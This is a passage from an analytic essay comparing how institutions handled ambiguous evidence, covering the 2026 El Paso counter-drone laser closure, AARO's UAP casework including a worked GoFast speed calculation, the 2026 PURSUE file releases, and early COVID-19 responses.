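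Nobody had told the FAA. A laser beam that misses its target keeps going and can blind a pilot, and the FAA was due to discuss that risk with the Pentagon on 20 February. Late on 10 February, it closed the airspace within ten miles of El Paso for ten days, citing only "special security reasons". It lifted the order after seven or eight hours. According to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, the FAA had agreed to reopen the airspace if the Pentagon postponed further laser tests until after a safety review.

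The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by then airlines had cancelled 14 flights and medical flights had diverted to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away. The mayor had received no warning.

Officials' accounts of the closure conflicted within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that the FAA and the military had stopped "a cartel drone incursion". Crellin's *El Paso flights resume after anti-drone laser testing* (2026) reports that other officials anonymously told reporters the FAA had acted because of the laser. Mexico's president said she had no information about drones at the border. The laser's target is also uncertain. DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas* (2026) mentions several balloons, while an Associated Press story on OPB's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) says the laser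 hit nothing. The most widely reported explanation, that the target was a party balloon, rests on unnamed sources.

CBP and the FAA each acted on ambiguous evidence, but about different dangers. CBP had better grounds for suspicion than NORAD had in 2023, since a small object near the border could easily be a cartel's drone. But when 148 drones a day come near the border, letting one more go does little harm, while firing a laser near a busy airport could do a great deal. CBP therefore needed strong evidence before firing, and it doesn't seem to have looked closely enough to get it.

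The FAA thought the laser might seriously endanger airliners and said the Pentagon had not given it the data to assess the risk. That made a short closure defensible, but a ten-day closure with no notice to hospitals was an overreaction. The two agencies could have avoided it by agreeing beforehand to delay using the laser.

On 26 February soldiers near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles away, used a laser to destroy a "seemingly threatening" drone. It belonged to CBP, which had launched it without telling them (Ding (2026), in *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). CBP already had the information needed to identify the drone, so better sensors were unnecessary this time.

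The Pentagon said that 14 months of coordination had preceded the El Paso incident and that the law did not require the FAA's approval, according to a letter from Democratic senator Duckworth (2026) requesting an investigation. In the letter, she counters that the same law requires a joint assessment of the risk to the airspace. Senator Maria Cantwell wrote in a letter that deploying the laser without adequate coordination "likely violated the law" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). In June a House committee backed requiring the Pentagon to report on what had caused the closure (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*).

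### The case for acting

The officials who fired had real threats in mind. China flew surveillance balloons over the United States, and NORAD missed four of them. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones hidden in trucks to hit Russian bombers thousands of kilometres from the front, so the Watchung captain's worry about explosives had some basis. Objects with no hostile purpose can also be dangerous. In October 2025 a weather balloon struck a United Airlines jet at 36,000 feet over Utah and cracked its windshield. That supports Dalton's concern about airliners, although the same concern applies equally to the hundreds of balloons that NORAD leaves alone.

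The border laser has also produced better results since February. On 10 April, after tests at a missile range, the FAA (2026) announced that it had found no undue risk to passenger aircraft with proper controls in place. The military began using the laser in the Rio Grande Valley on 25 August and destroyed 11 drones in ten days. It says suspected drone activity there fell by about 75%, according to *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026). This is encouraging but weak evidence because the period was short and, as military officials acknowledged, operators may have changed their routes.

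There is still some dispute about what the laser is hitting. The US command called the first drones hostile and linked them to cartels, while Mexico's defence ministry described them as commercial models that migrant smugglers used to watch the authorities (KEDT's *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border* (2026)).

VanHerck, now retired, has argued for trying gentler methods before lasers. He told CBS News that more than 80% of the drones people encounter around the world are commercial models, which defenders can take over by radio and land safely. Trying the radio first would also have been an easy test at El Paso. A party balloon doesn't respond to radio commands. Some drones don't either, but a target that ignored them and drifted with the wind would have warranted another check before anyone fired.

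## 2022 to 2026: investigating and publishing the UAP files

The Pentagon opened the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) in July 2022 to investigate pilots' sightings. It replaced the UAP Task Force, whose reports had informed the 2021 assessment. AARO has since explained hundreds of sightings, all as ordinary objects, and set aside hundreds more for lack of data. Some former officials say the government is hiding proof of something extraordinary. In 2026, the government began to publish many of its UAP files.

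### AARO's numbers

Reports came in much faster once the military encouraged them. ODNI's second assessment included 247 new reports received within 18 months, compared with 263 over the previous 17 years. According to a panel of outside experts in NASA's *UAP Independent Study Team Final Report* (2023), officials attributed the increase partly to weaker stigma. The increase is therefore poor evidence that there were more strange objects in the sky. Another 291 sightings had been reported by April 2023, according to Perez (2023), *Pentagon ups number of analyzed UFO reports, none a threat*.

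The next two annual reports show what became of the cases. The figures come from AARO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena* (2024), NewsNation's *Annual UFO report attributes most cases to common objects* and AARO's *Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*:

| | May 2023 to June 2024 | June 2024 to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
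| New reports | 757 | 319 |
| Explained | 292 (39%) | 117 (37%) |
| Shelved for lack of data | 444 (59%) | 191 (60%) |
| Marked for further study | 21 (3%) | 9 (3%) |

The explained cases include 174 from the first period that AARO closed shortly before publication and three from the second that were awaiting its director's approval. In the second period, AARO also merged two reports into other cases. The explanations were balloons, birds, satellites, aircraft and drones, plus one rocket launch and one person with a jet pack. None pointed to advanced foreign technology.

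These are still the newest official figures, though they stop at 30 May 2025, when AARO held 1,870 reports. AARO published them in July 2026, months later than its usual schedule, as The Black Vault's *AARO Releases FY2025 UAP Report Months After Statutory Deadline* (2026) points out.

A few of the open cases are worrying. Navy crews off Virginia reported about 100 objects in the air and two vessels on the water that were probably uncrewed. In other cases, witnesses near sensitive sites described objects that outperformed any known technology, but AARO received no technical data with their accounts.

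### Why unresolved cases pile up

In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, then a graduate student, found a radio source that pulsed so regularly that it seemed artificial. Because it kept pulsing, astronomers could keep observing it, and they worked out that it was a spinning neutron star. NASA's panel contrasts discoveries of this kind with UAP reports, which are mostly chance observations by sensors built for other purposes. Once the object flies away, investigators can't observe it again to collect what the sensor failed to record. Records of the sensor's type, settings and position are often missing too.

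A case with too little data therefore usually stays that way, while new cases keep arriving. AARO currently puts about six of every ten reports it receives into what it calls an "active archive" in case other records turn up.

Satellites are the main exception. AARO acquired new three-dimensional modelling software in the second period and used it to attribute 238 reports to flares, which are flashes of sunlight reflected off satellites. That was nearly two-thirds of the 370 cases, old and new, it closed in that period. Many flare reports came from airline pilots who could offer only a verbal description. This was often enough because satellites, unlike party balloons, follow predictable orbits, so an analyst can calculate which ones were in the reported part of the sky at the time, even years later.

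Civilian pilots tended to estimate that the lights they saw were at 45,000 to 60,000 feet, but many of those lights turned out to be satellites, which orbit at least ten times higher. People are very bad at judging the distance of an unfamiliar object against an empty sky, and when they misjudge its distance, they also misjudge its speed.

### GoFast, step by step

The GoFast video shows how large that error can be. In January 2015 a Navy F/A-18F off Florida filmed a small round object that seemed to race along just above the sea. The camera's display showed its angles, the jet's altitude and speed, and the range to the object. AARO's *“Go Fast” Case Resolution* (2025) relies on the public copy of the video, because the original file no longer exists. It uses 13 seconds in which the jet held a steady speed and bank:

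| Reading | Start | 13 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| Camera angle below the horizontal | 29° | 35° |
| Camera angle left of the jet's nose | 49° | 57° |
| Range to the object | 7,408 m | 6,297 m |
| Jet's altitude | 7,620 m | 7,623 m |

The calculation then runs as follows:

1. **Height.** The range is the long side of a right-angled triangle, so the object was 7,408 × sin 29° = 3,591 m below the jet. Its altitude was 7,620 − 3,591 = 4,029 m, or about 13,200 feet, which is nowhere near the sea.
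2. **First position.** The horizontal distance was 7,408 × cos 29° = 6,479 m. With the camera pointing 49° to the left, the object was 4,251 m ahead of the jet and 4,890 m to its left.
3. **The jet's movement.** A jet flying at 190 m/s in a 14° bank follows a circle of radius v²/(g tan 14°), or 14,759 m. In 13 seconds it turned 9.6° to the left and moved 2,461 m forward and 207 m left.
4. **Second position.** The same triangle, with the 9.6° turn added to the camera's angle, puts the object 2,049 m ahead of the jet's new position, 4,734 m to the left and 3,612 m below. Measured from the jet's starting point, that is 4,510 m ahead and 4,941 m left.
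5. **Speed.** The object had moved 259 m forward, 51 m left and 21 m down. The total is √(259² + 51² + 21²) = 265 m in 13 seconds, which is 20 m/s or about 45 mph.

NASA's panel used a 22-second stretch and found that the object had moved about 390 m, an average of 40 mph.

The object looked fast because the camera followed it while the sea streamed past behind it. The point where the camera's line of sight, extended past the object, met the water moved about 2,240 m in 13 seconds, or 385 mph. That is how fast the object seems to move if a viewer assumes it is just above the water. Nearly all of that apparent speed comes from the jet's own motion, an effect called parallax.

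Wind complicates the result because the display gives the jet's speed through the air, which was itself moving at 116 mph at the jet's altitude and 69 mph at the object's. The jet's heading is unknown, so AARO tried every direction and found that the object was moving at between 5 and 92 mph relative to the air around it. If the jet was flying into the wind, the object's speed was only 5 mph, because the 47 mph difference between the two winds accounts for almost all of the calculated 45 mph. The object could then have been a drifting balloon. If the wind was behind the jet, the object was moving through the air at about 92 mph, too fast for a balloon.

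AARO has high confidence that the object did nothing extraordinary, but it could not say what the object was. A partner agency estimated that the object was a metre across or less. It was colder than the sea, so NASA's panel saw no sign of a hot engine.

At a Senate hearing in November 2024, AARO (2024) gave a single speed of 45 mph, and critics questioned the finding that month in Liberation Times' *Broken AARO*. The February 2025 paper is more convincing because it accounts for the wind and anyone can redo its arithmetic.

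### The claims of a hidden programme

On 26 July 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer who had worked with the UAP Task Force, testified under oath to a House subcommittee. He said he had learned through his official duties of a decades-long programme to retrieve crashed craft and copy their technology, and that officials had refused him access to it. He said he had interviewed more than 40 witnesses and given the classified details to the intelligence agencies' inspector general. He also said that the government held craft of non-human origin and was running a disinformation campaign to hide the truth.

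On this view, the public has seen no proof because the proof is classified, and AARO has found none because the programme's managers deny the office access. Former officials repeated parts of the story at a House hearing in November 2024. At another hearing in September 2025, a congressman played a video that seemed to show an American missile hitting an object off Yemen without destroying it, though the object could not be identified from the clip alone.

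The government's record gives people some reason to distrust it. In the 1950s, the Air Force concealed U-2 flights behind false explanations. According to *Between Disclosure and Conspiracy* (Bastos and Duarte, 2026), Richard Doty, who worked for the Air Force's investigations office, acknowledged that in the 1980s he fed disinformation, including faked documents, to the UFO researcher Paul Bennewitz. False stories about crashed spacecraft helped conceal secret aircraft. This history makes both official denials and insiders' stories about crashed spacecraft less reliable, since some of those stories began as government deceptions.

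AARO's historical review of March 2024 examined government investigations since 1945 and found no evidence of alien life or technology (Tucker, 2024, *Pentagon report*). The review attributed the story of a hidden programme largely to a small group of people repeating it to one another. If that is right, Grusch's 40 witnesses are much closer to one independent source than to 40. AARO also had a supposed spacecraft fragment tested, and it was an ordinary manufactured alloy. An article in The Debrief replied that the review trivialised the subject at a time when intrusions into military airspace were increasing.

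The reliability of AARO's denial depends on its access to information. By law it may receive UAP information at any level of classification, but it can't read files that nobody tells it about. Grusch declined to be interviewed by AARO in 2023, and Bastos and Duarte cite messages in which former official Christopher Mellon and AARO's director discussed what legal protection Grusch would have.

The better argument against the claims is that in more than three years nobody has produced a document, a sample or a location that outsiders could check. A programme that had run for decades would have employed many people, some of whom would probably have kept something. AARO invites people with first-hand knowledge to contact it through its website. Of the 262 who did so in the year to May 2025, it found 255 outside its remit and asked seven for an interview. None of this disproves a hidden programme,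 but testimony that nobody can check is weak support for such an improbable claim.

The more modest complaint, that the government withholds data it could release, has much better support.

### The 2026 releases

In February 2026 President Trump directed agencies to find and release their files on UFOs and alien life. The Pentagon published the first 162 files on 8 May and invited the public to draw its own conclusions. The files came from several agencies and dated back to the late 1940s, according to ABC News' *Pentagon releases declassified UFO files from various federal agencies* (2026). The scheme is called PURSUE, for Presidential Unsealing and Reporting System for UAP Encounters.

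More batches followed every few weeks. The sixth, on 18 September, included papers on a secretive military programme that had studied aerospace threats (CBS News' *Pentagon releases more UFO files, including documents on secretive military program* (2026)). Richardson reports that the eighth, on 20 November, contained 40 documents and three videos, one of which shows an object near a Navy vessel in the Middle East. The Pentagon said it was preparing the next batch (Newsroom America's *Pentagon Publishes Eighth Release of Declassified UFO Files on WAR.GOV/UFO* (2026)) but had not published it by early December.

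Outside scientists soon found that the videos lacked the data that had made GoFast solvable. In *Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos*, Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2026) examined the 112 videos in the first five batches. To calculate an object's speed from its movement across a screen, an analyst needs the range to the object, the aircraft's velocity, the camera's field of view and the angle of the object's path. None of the videos gave the range, and the Pentagon had blacked out most of the displays.

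One clip from 1996 shows how much this matters. An object crosses the frame in about a tenth of a second, moving 142 pixels per frame at 30 frames per second. Markings on the image imply about 2,030 pixels per radian, so the line of sight to the object was turning at 142 × 30/2,030 = 2.1 radians per second. Its sideways speed relative to the aircraft is that figure multiplied by the range:

| Range | Size of the object | Sideways speed relative to the aircraft |
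|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.6 m | 235 mph |
| 1 km | 12 m | 4,700 mph |

The first row fits a bird that the aircraft flew past, while the second would require an astonishing machine, and the video is consistent with both. In *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos* (Hanks, 2026), Kopparapu said that range was perhaps the most important missing quantity. Both scientists sit on a council that advises the government on UAP, and they hope to influence what later releases include.

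A video in the September batch came with a crew's report of six small spheres over the Middle East, flying at an estimated 480 mph and changing direction together. In *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video*, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues (2026) measured the brightness of each object in every frame. Each flickered at its own steady rate, between 7.1 and 7.9 times a second, which is within the range of birds' wingbeats. Flicker can be measured even when the distance to the objects is unknown.

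They then tested other explanations. Artificial dots of constant brightness, added to the video and compressed in the same way, varied by less than 2%, while the objects varied by 12% to 26%. Flying animals filmed in infrared from the ground flickered much as the objects did. The video also showed an island, which the team matched to a map of Qaruh, off Kuwait, and used for scale. The objects appeared to cross the sea at 665 mph, but a bird hovering at about three-quarters of the aircraft's height would appear to move just as fast. At that height, each object would be at most 30 cm across.

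The evidence points strongly to a small flock of birds, though the redacted data could still rule that out. The team included both Avi Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who has argued that an interstellar object might be alien technology, and Michael Shermer of the Skeptics Society. They found similar flickering in 27 objects in twelve other released videos. They also worked out that the aircraft was flying at about 19,000 feet, a figure the Pentagon had redacted. The redaction made the analysis harder but did not keep the altitude secret.

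Protecting the secrets of new sensors is a legitimate reason to redact footage. But the Pentagon had already published the range and camera angles for the GoFast video, and those numbers resolved most of the mystery.

### Does publishing help?

Sean Kirkpatrick, AARO's first director, has warned that releasing files without analysis feeds speculation. The researchers Bastos and Duarte reach a more hopeful conclusion about disclosure in general. They studied posts up to December 2024 on two Reddit forums, r/UFO and r/UAP. A language model sorted about 63,000 threads by theme, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human coders on a sample of 50 threads. They then listed more than 50 disclosure events from 2018 to 2024, such as hearings and official reports, and tested whether daily activity on each theme rose or fell around them.

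Threads about disclosure and transparency increased within a day of these events, while threads about conspiracy theories had no immediate link to them. Bastos and Duarte call this a "transparency effect" and conclude that official openness counters conspiracy narratives.

The evidence is much weaker than that conclusion suggests. The correlations were about 0.10, so the events account for roughly 1% of the daily variation in those themes. People talk about disclosure on the day of a disclosure, but that doesn't show that they trust the government more. In these communities, "disclosure" often means officials admitting that they have been hiding something, so a thread about it can easily be a conspiracy theory. The list of events also includes congressional testimony, some of which alleges a cover-up. Bastos and Duarte acknowledge that the effects are modest and do not establish causation,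 and their data end more than a year before the first PURSUE files.

Kirkpatrick's warning is also untested, but the 2026 videos give it some support. A viewer who sees a clip with no range and no explanation can't tell a bird from a supersonic craft. But the same releases let outsiders identify the probable flock of birds within weeks. Publication seems to help most when the files include enough measurements for someone to prove an explanation wrong.

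France has long published its files with more guidance. GEIPAN, a small group within the French space agency, CNES, has its origins in 1977 and began putting its case files online in 2007. Its investigators score each case on two scales. Strangeness measures how far the report is from any known phenomenon, and consistency measures how much information there is and how reliable it is. They then put the case in one of four classes:

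- **A:** identified with certainty.
- **B:** probably identified.
- **C:** impossible to identify because the data are too poor.
- **D:** still unexplained after an investigation, despite good data.

About a third of the cases are in class C and only about 3% in class D, which shows readers that most of the unexplained cases are merely badly recorded. AARO makes nearly the same distinction internally when it separates shelved cases from the few it marks for further study. Those few make up 3% of its cases, close to the French figure, but AARO has not finished studying them.

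Graded this way, most of the PURSUE videos that are still unexplained would probably be class C, however fast the objects appear to move. The Pentagon could add such a grade to every file without declassifying anything more, since the grade would only indicate how much evidence its own analysts had.

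## Which features of the evidence went with which error

The two records describe eight episodes in enough detail to compare. Some entries below are judgements, especially under "last error", because most institutions have more than one past error to choose from.

| Episode | Did the danger grow during the wait? | Could officials get more data quickly? | Who held the data? | Stigma? | Last error | Cheap, reversible step | What happened |
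|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Yes | Yes, by testing contacts and pneumonia patients | Chinese hospitals, laboratories and officials | Yes, for doctors who spoke up | Miss (Ebola, 2014) | Wider testing | Underreaction |
| February 2020 | Yes, doubling about every three days | Yes, by testing | Nobody, until governments tested | Some, for seeming alarmist | Varied by country | Testing and tracing | Underreaction |
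| Airborne spread | Yes | Partly, from outbreaks | Scientists, mostly in public | Little | None clear | Opening windows | Underreaction |
| COVID-19 origins | No | No | Chinese authorities | Yes, until 2021 | None clear | Guarding against both routes | Partial paralysis |
| Navy sightings | No sign of it | Only about new sightings | US military | Strong | False alarms (1947–69) | Standard reporting | Paralysis, then data collection from 2019 |
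| 2023 shootdowns | No | Yes, by following the objects | NORAD and balloon owners | No | Miss (four balloons) | Tracking | Overreaction |
| New Jersey | No | Yes, from flight records | Federal agencies, and the public | No | None clear | Publishing solved cases | Overreaction, mostly by the public |
| El Paso | No | Yes, by looking again | Three federal agencies | No | Misses (border drones) | Trying a radio takeover | Overreaction |

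### Fast growth and late signs

All three underreactions involved a virus that spread while officials waited, and none of the other dangers clearly grew in that way. February 2020 shows why such growth is easy to underestimate. Half of the people who died of COVID-19 had caught it more than about 23 days earlier. If infections double every three days, they multiply about 200-fold in that time (2^(23/3) ≈ 203). With a death rate of 1%, a country's first death therefore suggests about 100 infections three weeks earlier and about 20,000 by the day of the death, which is probably far more than a minister who hears of one death would imagine.

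Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, call a threat of this kind a creeping crisis. It develops over time and space, smaller events foreshadow it, public attention comes and goes, and authorities do too little about it. Attention does not necessarily rise with the damage the threat could do, so treating a symptom can make people lose interest while the cause gets worse. Their examples include AIDS, which American politicians ignored for years until the actor Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, and early 2020, when countries watched the virus spread from one to the next and carried on as before.

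The concept of a creeping crisis describes February 2020 well but can't predict which threats governments will neglect, because its definition already includes doing too little. "Creeping" is also an odd word for cases that double every three days. Boin and colleagues suggest that a problem's characteristics hardly affect how much attention it gets. They write that people can worry about problems for which no evidence exists, such as UFOs. ODNI had 144 military reports a year later, so this overstates the lack of evidence, but it is a fair challenge to explaining errors by features of the evidence.

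Some episodes support the challenge. Taiwan, South Korea and Vietnam faced the same virus, with the same growth and delays, and acted early. In 1976 American officials feared this kind of fast, hidden spread, and they overreacted. Growth also explains little about how health agencies handled airborne spread. By July 2020 it was clear that the virus was spreading fast, but the agencies kept their advice because they wanted the aerosol scientists to prove their case first. So when a virus spreads fast and the signs come late, waiting does more harm and the harm is harder to see, but officials who expect this can still act in time.

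### A recent miss

The three shootdowns of February 2023 came within a week of NORAD's commander admitting that it had missed earlier Chinese balloons, a failure the commander called a "domain awareness gap" (Martinez and Seyler, 2023, *Chinese surveillance balloons during Trump, early Biden admin not spotted by NORAD*).

Meyer (2016) argues in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats* that institutions tend to overapply the lesson of their last vivid incident. After a failure, they become more sensitive to anything that looks similar and promote people who had warned of danger, who may be more pessimistic than their colleagues without being better forecasters. Institutions can then swing from underreaction to overreaction. Meyer finds misapplied lessons in all six cases he studied. He classes three as underreactions (the 9/11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the 2014 Ukraine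 crisis) and three as overreactions (the invasion of Iraq, the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2010 closure of European airspace).

The airspace closure followed the eruption of an Icelandic volcano. Under aviation guidance, pilots had to avoid volcanic ash at any concentration, whether a trace or a dangerous cloud. Authorities therefore cut flights by more than 80% within three days, which cost the industry over $1.7 billion. Five days after the eruption, they began to let flights resume under a system of three zones based on ash concentration.

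Some of NORAD's swing was justified. Counting the four balloons it had missed raised the known number from the one everybody saw to five, so officials had good reason to be about five times as suspicious of the next slow object. But the earlier estimate of one Chinese balloon for every 150 long-lasting harmless ones already includes all five. Without the missed ones, it would have been one for every 750, and neither rate is high enough to justify firing.

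The WHO's behavior in January 2020 doesn't fit this explanation well. Its latest public rebuke was for declaring the Ebola emergency too late, yet it still waited. Governments of places that SARS had hit hard, such as Taiwan, did act early. Perhaps institutions learn more from an epidemic at home than from a critical report. Either way, a recent miss seems to lower the threshold for action. Whether that action looks like foresight or panic depends on whether the threat is real, so a recent miss predicts action better than it predicts overreaction.

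The feature is also easy to fit to any outcome, because people can choose which error counts as the last one. Someone explaining the WHO's caution could choose the 2009 pandemic instead of Ebola.

Meyer's other two causes are strong preferences for a particular outcome and institutional silos, bodies that each focus on one kind of threat and neglect the effects on everyone else. Silos mattered at El Paso, where border officers fired a laser near a busy airport without the aviation regulator's knowledge. Meyer expects overreaction mainly where one body is solely responsible for prevention, and underreaction where the people monitoring a risk have weak links to those managing it. But at El Paso several agencies shared the responsibility, and two of them overreacted.

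### Evidence that nobody can collect again

The origin of COVID-19 is the clearest case of a question that stays open because the evidence is gone or out of reach. Nobody can observe the first infection again, and China controls most of the surviving records. China also held much of the evidence about the outbreak in January 2020, but the uncertainty then lasted weeks instead of years. Infected travellers provided new evidence abroad, and the Imperial estimate was based on them. Unlike a past infection, a growing danger keeps producing evidence in places its first observers don't control.

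This explanation fits the Navy sightings poorly, because no foreign government was withholding anything. The US military held the data but for decades had no office to collect it, and pilots kept quiet for fear of ridicule. Once the Navy had a reporting procedure, it received hundreds of reports within a few years. A single sighting may never be explained, but the wider question stayed open for so long because nobody was gathering new cases.

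These are different kinds of inaction. *Inaction, under-reaction action and incapacity*, a study of Italian vaccination policy, describes four kinds that the political scientists Allan McConnell and Paul 't Hart distinguish:

- Ideological inaction comes from beliefs about what the state should do.
- Imposed inaction comes from deadlock between institutions.
- Reluctant inaction comes from a lack of tools or resources.
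- Inadvertent inaction happens when officials under stress cannot see what is important.

The intelligence agencies' failure to settle the virus's origin is mostly of the reluctant kind, because they lacked the samples. The neglect of UAP after 1969 is closer to the ideological kind, because Condon's study had persuaded the Air Force that the subject was not worth the effort.

Faster detection may not remedy all of this. Researchers at University College London identified 38 warning systems for infectious diseases and found that 33 of them monitored threats only after they had reached animals or people, according to 360info. Researchers Claudia Fernandez de Cordoba Farini and Ilan Kelman recommend watching earlier causes too, such as the destruction of ecosystems and the illegal wildlife trade.

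The examples in Fernandez de Cordoba Farini's *Preparedness efforts for health threats* suggest that detection is the smaller problem. In January 2003 Chinese experts sent provincial officials a report on what turned out to be SARS, but it was marked "top secret", and for three days nobody with permission to open it was available. In 2022 countries rated their ability to detect health threats at 80% on average, but their communication of risks at only 67% and their infection control at 60%. According to the paper, most countries outside Asia also ignored the 2020 emergency declaration for up to six weeks.

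A government that ignores an official emergency is unlikely to act on news of a cleared forest. Such news is also weak evidence of a coming epidemic, with a likelihood ratio close to 1, because most cleared forests don't lead to one. It may justify steady preventive work, such as regulating wildlife markets, but rarely an alarm.

### Stigma and small steps

None of the three overreactions involved much stigma, and people in New Jersey reported drones freely. Fear of punishment or ridicule discouraged Navy pilots and doctors in Wuhan from reporting. The data were bad in both situations, because stigma kept careful observers silent and its absence let in reports from careless ones. But stigma doesn't always mean fewer reports, as the 1952 wave of sightings showed. Past false alarms can also cause stigma, so the two features sometimes overlap.

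A cheap, reversible step was available in all eight episodes, so its availability can't explain why they went differently. The episodes differed in whether officials treated that step as a real option. The WHO's committee saw a choice between a full emergency and no emergency, and it did too little. In 2023, officials chose between letting an object pass and destroying it, and they did too much. Framing a decision as yes or no is a common way to go wrong, but officials can also go wrong without it, as governments did in February 2020 when they neglected a range of modest measures available to them.

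### Incentives, breakdowns and hindsight

Features of the evidence may matter less than what officials stood to gain or lose. Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, argues that politicians sometimes choose to overreact to please voters or underreact to avoid blame, though researchers usually treat disproportionate policies as mistakes. Such policies can work. In 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and Maor regards this unlimited commitment as a successful way to calm a panic.

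To show that a disproportionate response was deliberate, Maor asks for evidence that policymakers saw it as disproportionate, set their measures in a way highly likely to make it so, and debated it carefully. No public evidence from the eight episodes meets that standard. In 2023 a second balloon drifting across the country would have embarrassed the government, but officials cited airliners and military sites as their reasons for firing, and nobody has produced a memo calling the missiles excessive. The closest example is from 1976, when the health secretary reasoned that no administration could tell voters it had declined to pay for vaccine, but he seems to have believed the response was proportionate.

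The incentives to hide an outbreak are better documented. In a 2015 survey of the national offices that report to the WHO, 40% of countries worried that reporting a possible emergency would damage their public image, 33% worried about tourism or trade, and 45% worried about confidentiality. These figures, also from Fernandez de Cordoba Farini, suggest that China's delays in January 2020 had motives that many other governments share.

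Incentives and social pressure are worse at explaining whether institutions reacted too little or too much. Hafsi and Baba (2022), in *Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction*, studied three countries and concluded that fear, and governments copying one another, pushed leaders into lockdowns that were overreactions. But governments had also been watching one another in February, when copying meant doing nothing, so imitation can reinforce either error. Maor and Howlett (2020), in *Explaining variations in state COVID-19 responses*, combine leaders' panic and limited attention with political calculation and institutional factors such as social trust. That is probably closer to the truth, though so many factors can explain almost any country's response after the fact.

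Another explanation is that the warnings were unpersuasive. In *Warning about war*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2020) examined how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations received warnings about Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. They argue that whether a warning persuades depends on the nature of the conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the person giving it and the person receiving it. They dispute the common view that leaders simply lack the will to listen. Meyer had earlier noted that many of the famous early warnings about Rwanda were, on closer reading, vague or not credible.

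Taiwan's email of 31 December 2019, which was less of a warning than officials later suggested, is a similar case. The theory works less well for the declaration of 30 January. That warning was public, specific and issued by the body responsible for it, yet most governments waited.

Organisational failure explains part of that wait. In *Have we already forgotten the lessons of COVID-19* (Joi, 2026), Nikki Ikani, who studies warnings at Leiden University, says that institutions filter and soften alerts as they pass up the hierarchy. Britain's 2016 pandemic exercises had shown that the country relied too heavily on outdated influenza plans, but influenza continued to dominate its planning. Faulty test kits hid the American epidemic, and near Fort Hancock soldiers destroyed a drone belonging to another federal agency. These failures would have caused trouble whatever the evidence looked like.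 They help explain why responses were bad, but not why some were too weak and others too strong.

Hindsight is a more serious problem, because it affects the labels in the table's last column. One check is to imagine the opposite outcome and see whether the label would still apply. If the El Paso target had been a cartel drone, firing a laser near an airport without telling the regulator would still have been reckless. If the Wuhan outbreak had died out, many people would have praised the WHO's patience, though the evidence on 22 January would still have met its criteria. The Lake Huron label depends most on the outcome, because few people would now mention the base rate if searchers had found Chinese cameras in the wreckage.

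Reviewers' expectations matter as well. In *Incomplete assessments*, Bavli, Sutton and colleagues (2026) read 25 BMJ articles on the lessons of the pandemic in Britain, Canada and the United States. Only 346 of about 54,000 words, or 0.6%, dealt with harms caused by the measures, and no article weighed costs against benefits. They also quote Francis Collins, who led the US National Institutes of Health, as saying that public health officials "attach infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life" and none to the disruption. In the threshold rule, an infinite M or a zero F gives a threshold of zero, which would justify any measure against any risk.

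This criticism is fair, especially of long school closures. But a word count measures what reviewers paid attention to, not whether they were wrong about early February 2020, when the main things governments neglected were testing and contact tracing.

### The trouble with famous episodes

All eight episodes are famous, and governments seldom become famous for handling ambiguous evidence well. In Engelsberg Ideas' *Wise warnings matter even more in this age of pandemics*, Suzanne Raine points out that the best warning may look like a false alarm, because it lets people prevent the harm. People remember the warnings that came too late. Meyer's study has the same bias toward failures. He chose his six cases partly because the news media had treated them as possible fiascos, and he looked for causes common to all of them without comparing them to well-handled threats.

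Two better-handled cases, the WHO's quick Ebola declaration in May 2026 and NORAD's decision not to shoot down the balloon over Utah in 2024, add a little support for the idea that an institution leans away from its last error. In both, though, officials also had better information than they had the first time.

The pattern in the table could easily be luck. If all six features were irrelevant and a coin toss decided whether each was present in each episode, the chance that a particular feature would perfectly separate the three underreactions from the other five episodes would be 2/2⁸, or about 0.8%. The chance that at least one of the six would do so would be about 5%. But the episodes are not independent, because the three underreactions belong to one pandemic and the three overreactions come from overlapping American agencies within three years. If each group is counted as one episode,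 only four remain, and the chance that at least one irrelevant feature separates the pandemic from the rest rises to 55%. The arithmetic of the delay is a better reason to believe that fast growth with late signs leads to underreaction, because it doesn't depend on these episodes.

### Is doubting UFOs the same mistake?

Two writers compared the cases directly in the weeks before ODNI published its 2021 assessment. One was the epidemiologist Galea, who argued in *UFOs, COVID, and the return of radical uncertainty* that both cases exposed a bias toward normality, the habit of assuming that tomorrow will resemble today. Galea concluded that people should be humbler about what they can predict, and did not claim that the objects were alien.

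In UnHerd's *Alien life is out there* (2021), the novelist Sean Thomas recalled that friends laughed when Thomas tried to warn them about the virus in February 2020. A year later, Thomas noticed the same urge to laugh at talk of alien craft and wondered whether laughing was the same mistake.

Before 2019, scientists knew of two new coronaviruses that caused severe disease, SARS and MERS, and SARS had caused an international epidemic. Two examples are a very small sample, but they suggest that the chance of a serious outbreak was well above zero. By mid-February 2020, there were also tens of thousands of confirmed COVID-19 cases and clear proof that the virus spread between people.

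The UAP record is the reverse. AARO explained 409 of the new reports it received between May 2023 and May 2025, and all 409 had ordinary explanations. If none of n independent cases is extraordinary, the true share of extraordinary cases is probably below 3/n (a 95% limit), which is 0.7% here. Project Blue Book found ordinary explanations for roughly 10,000 reports, which would lower the limit to 0.03%, though its staff were quick to accept such explanations.

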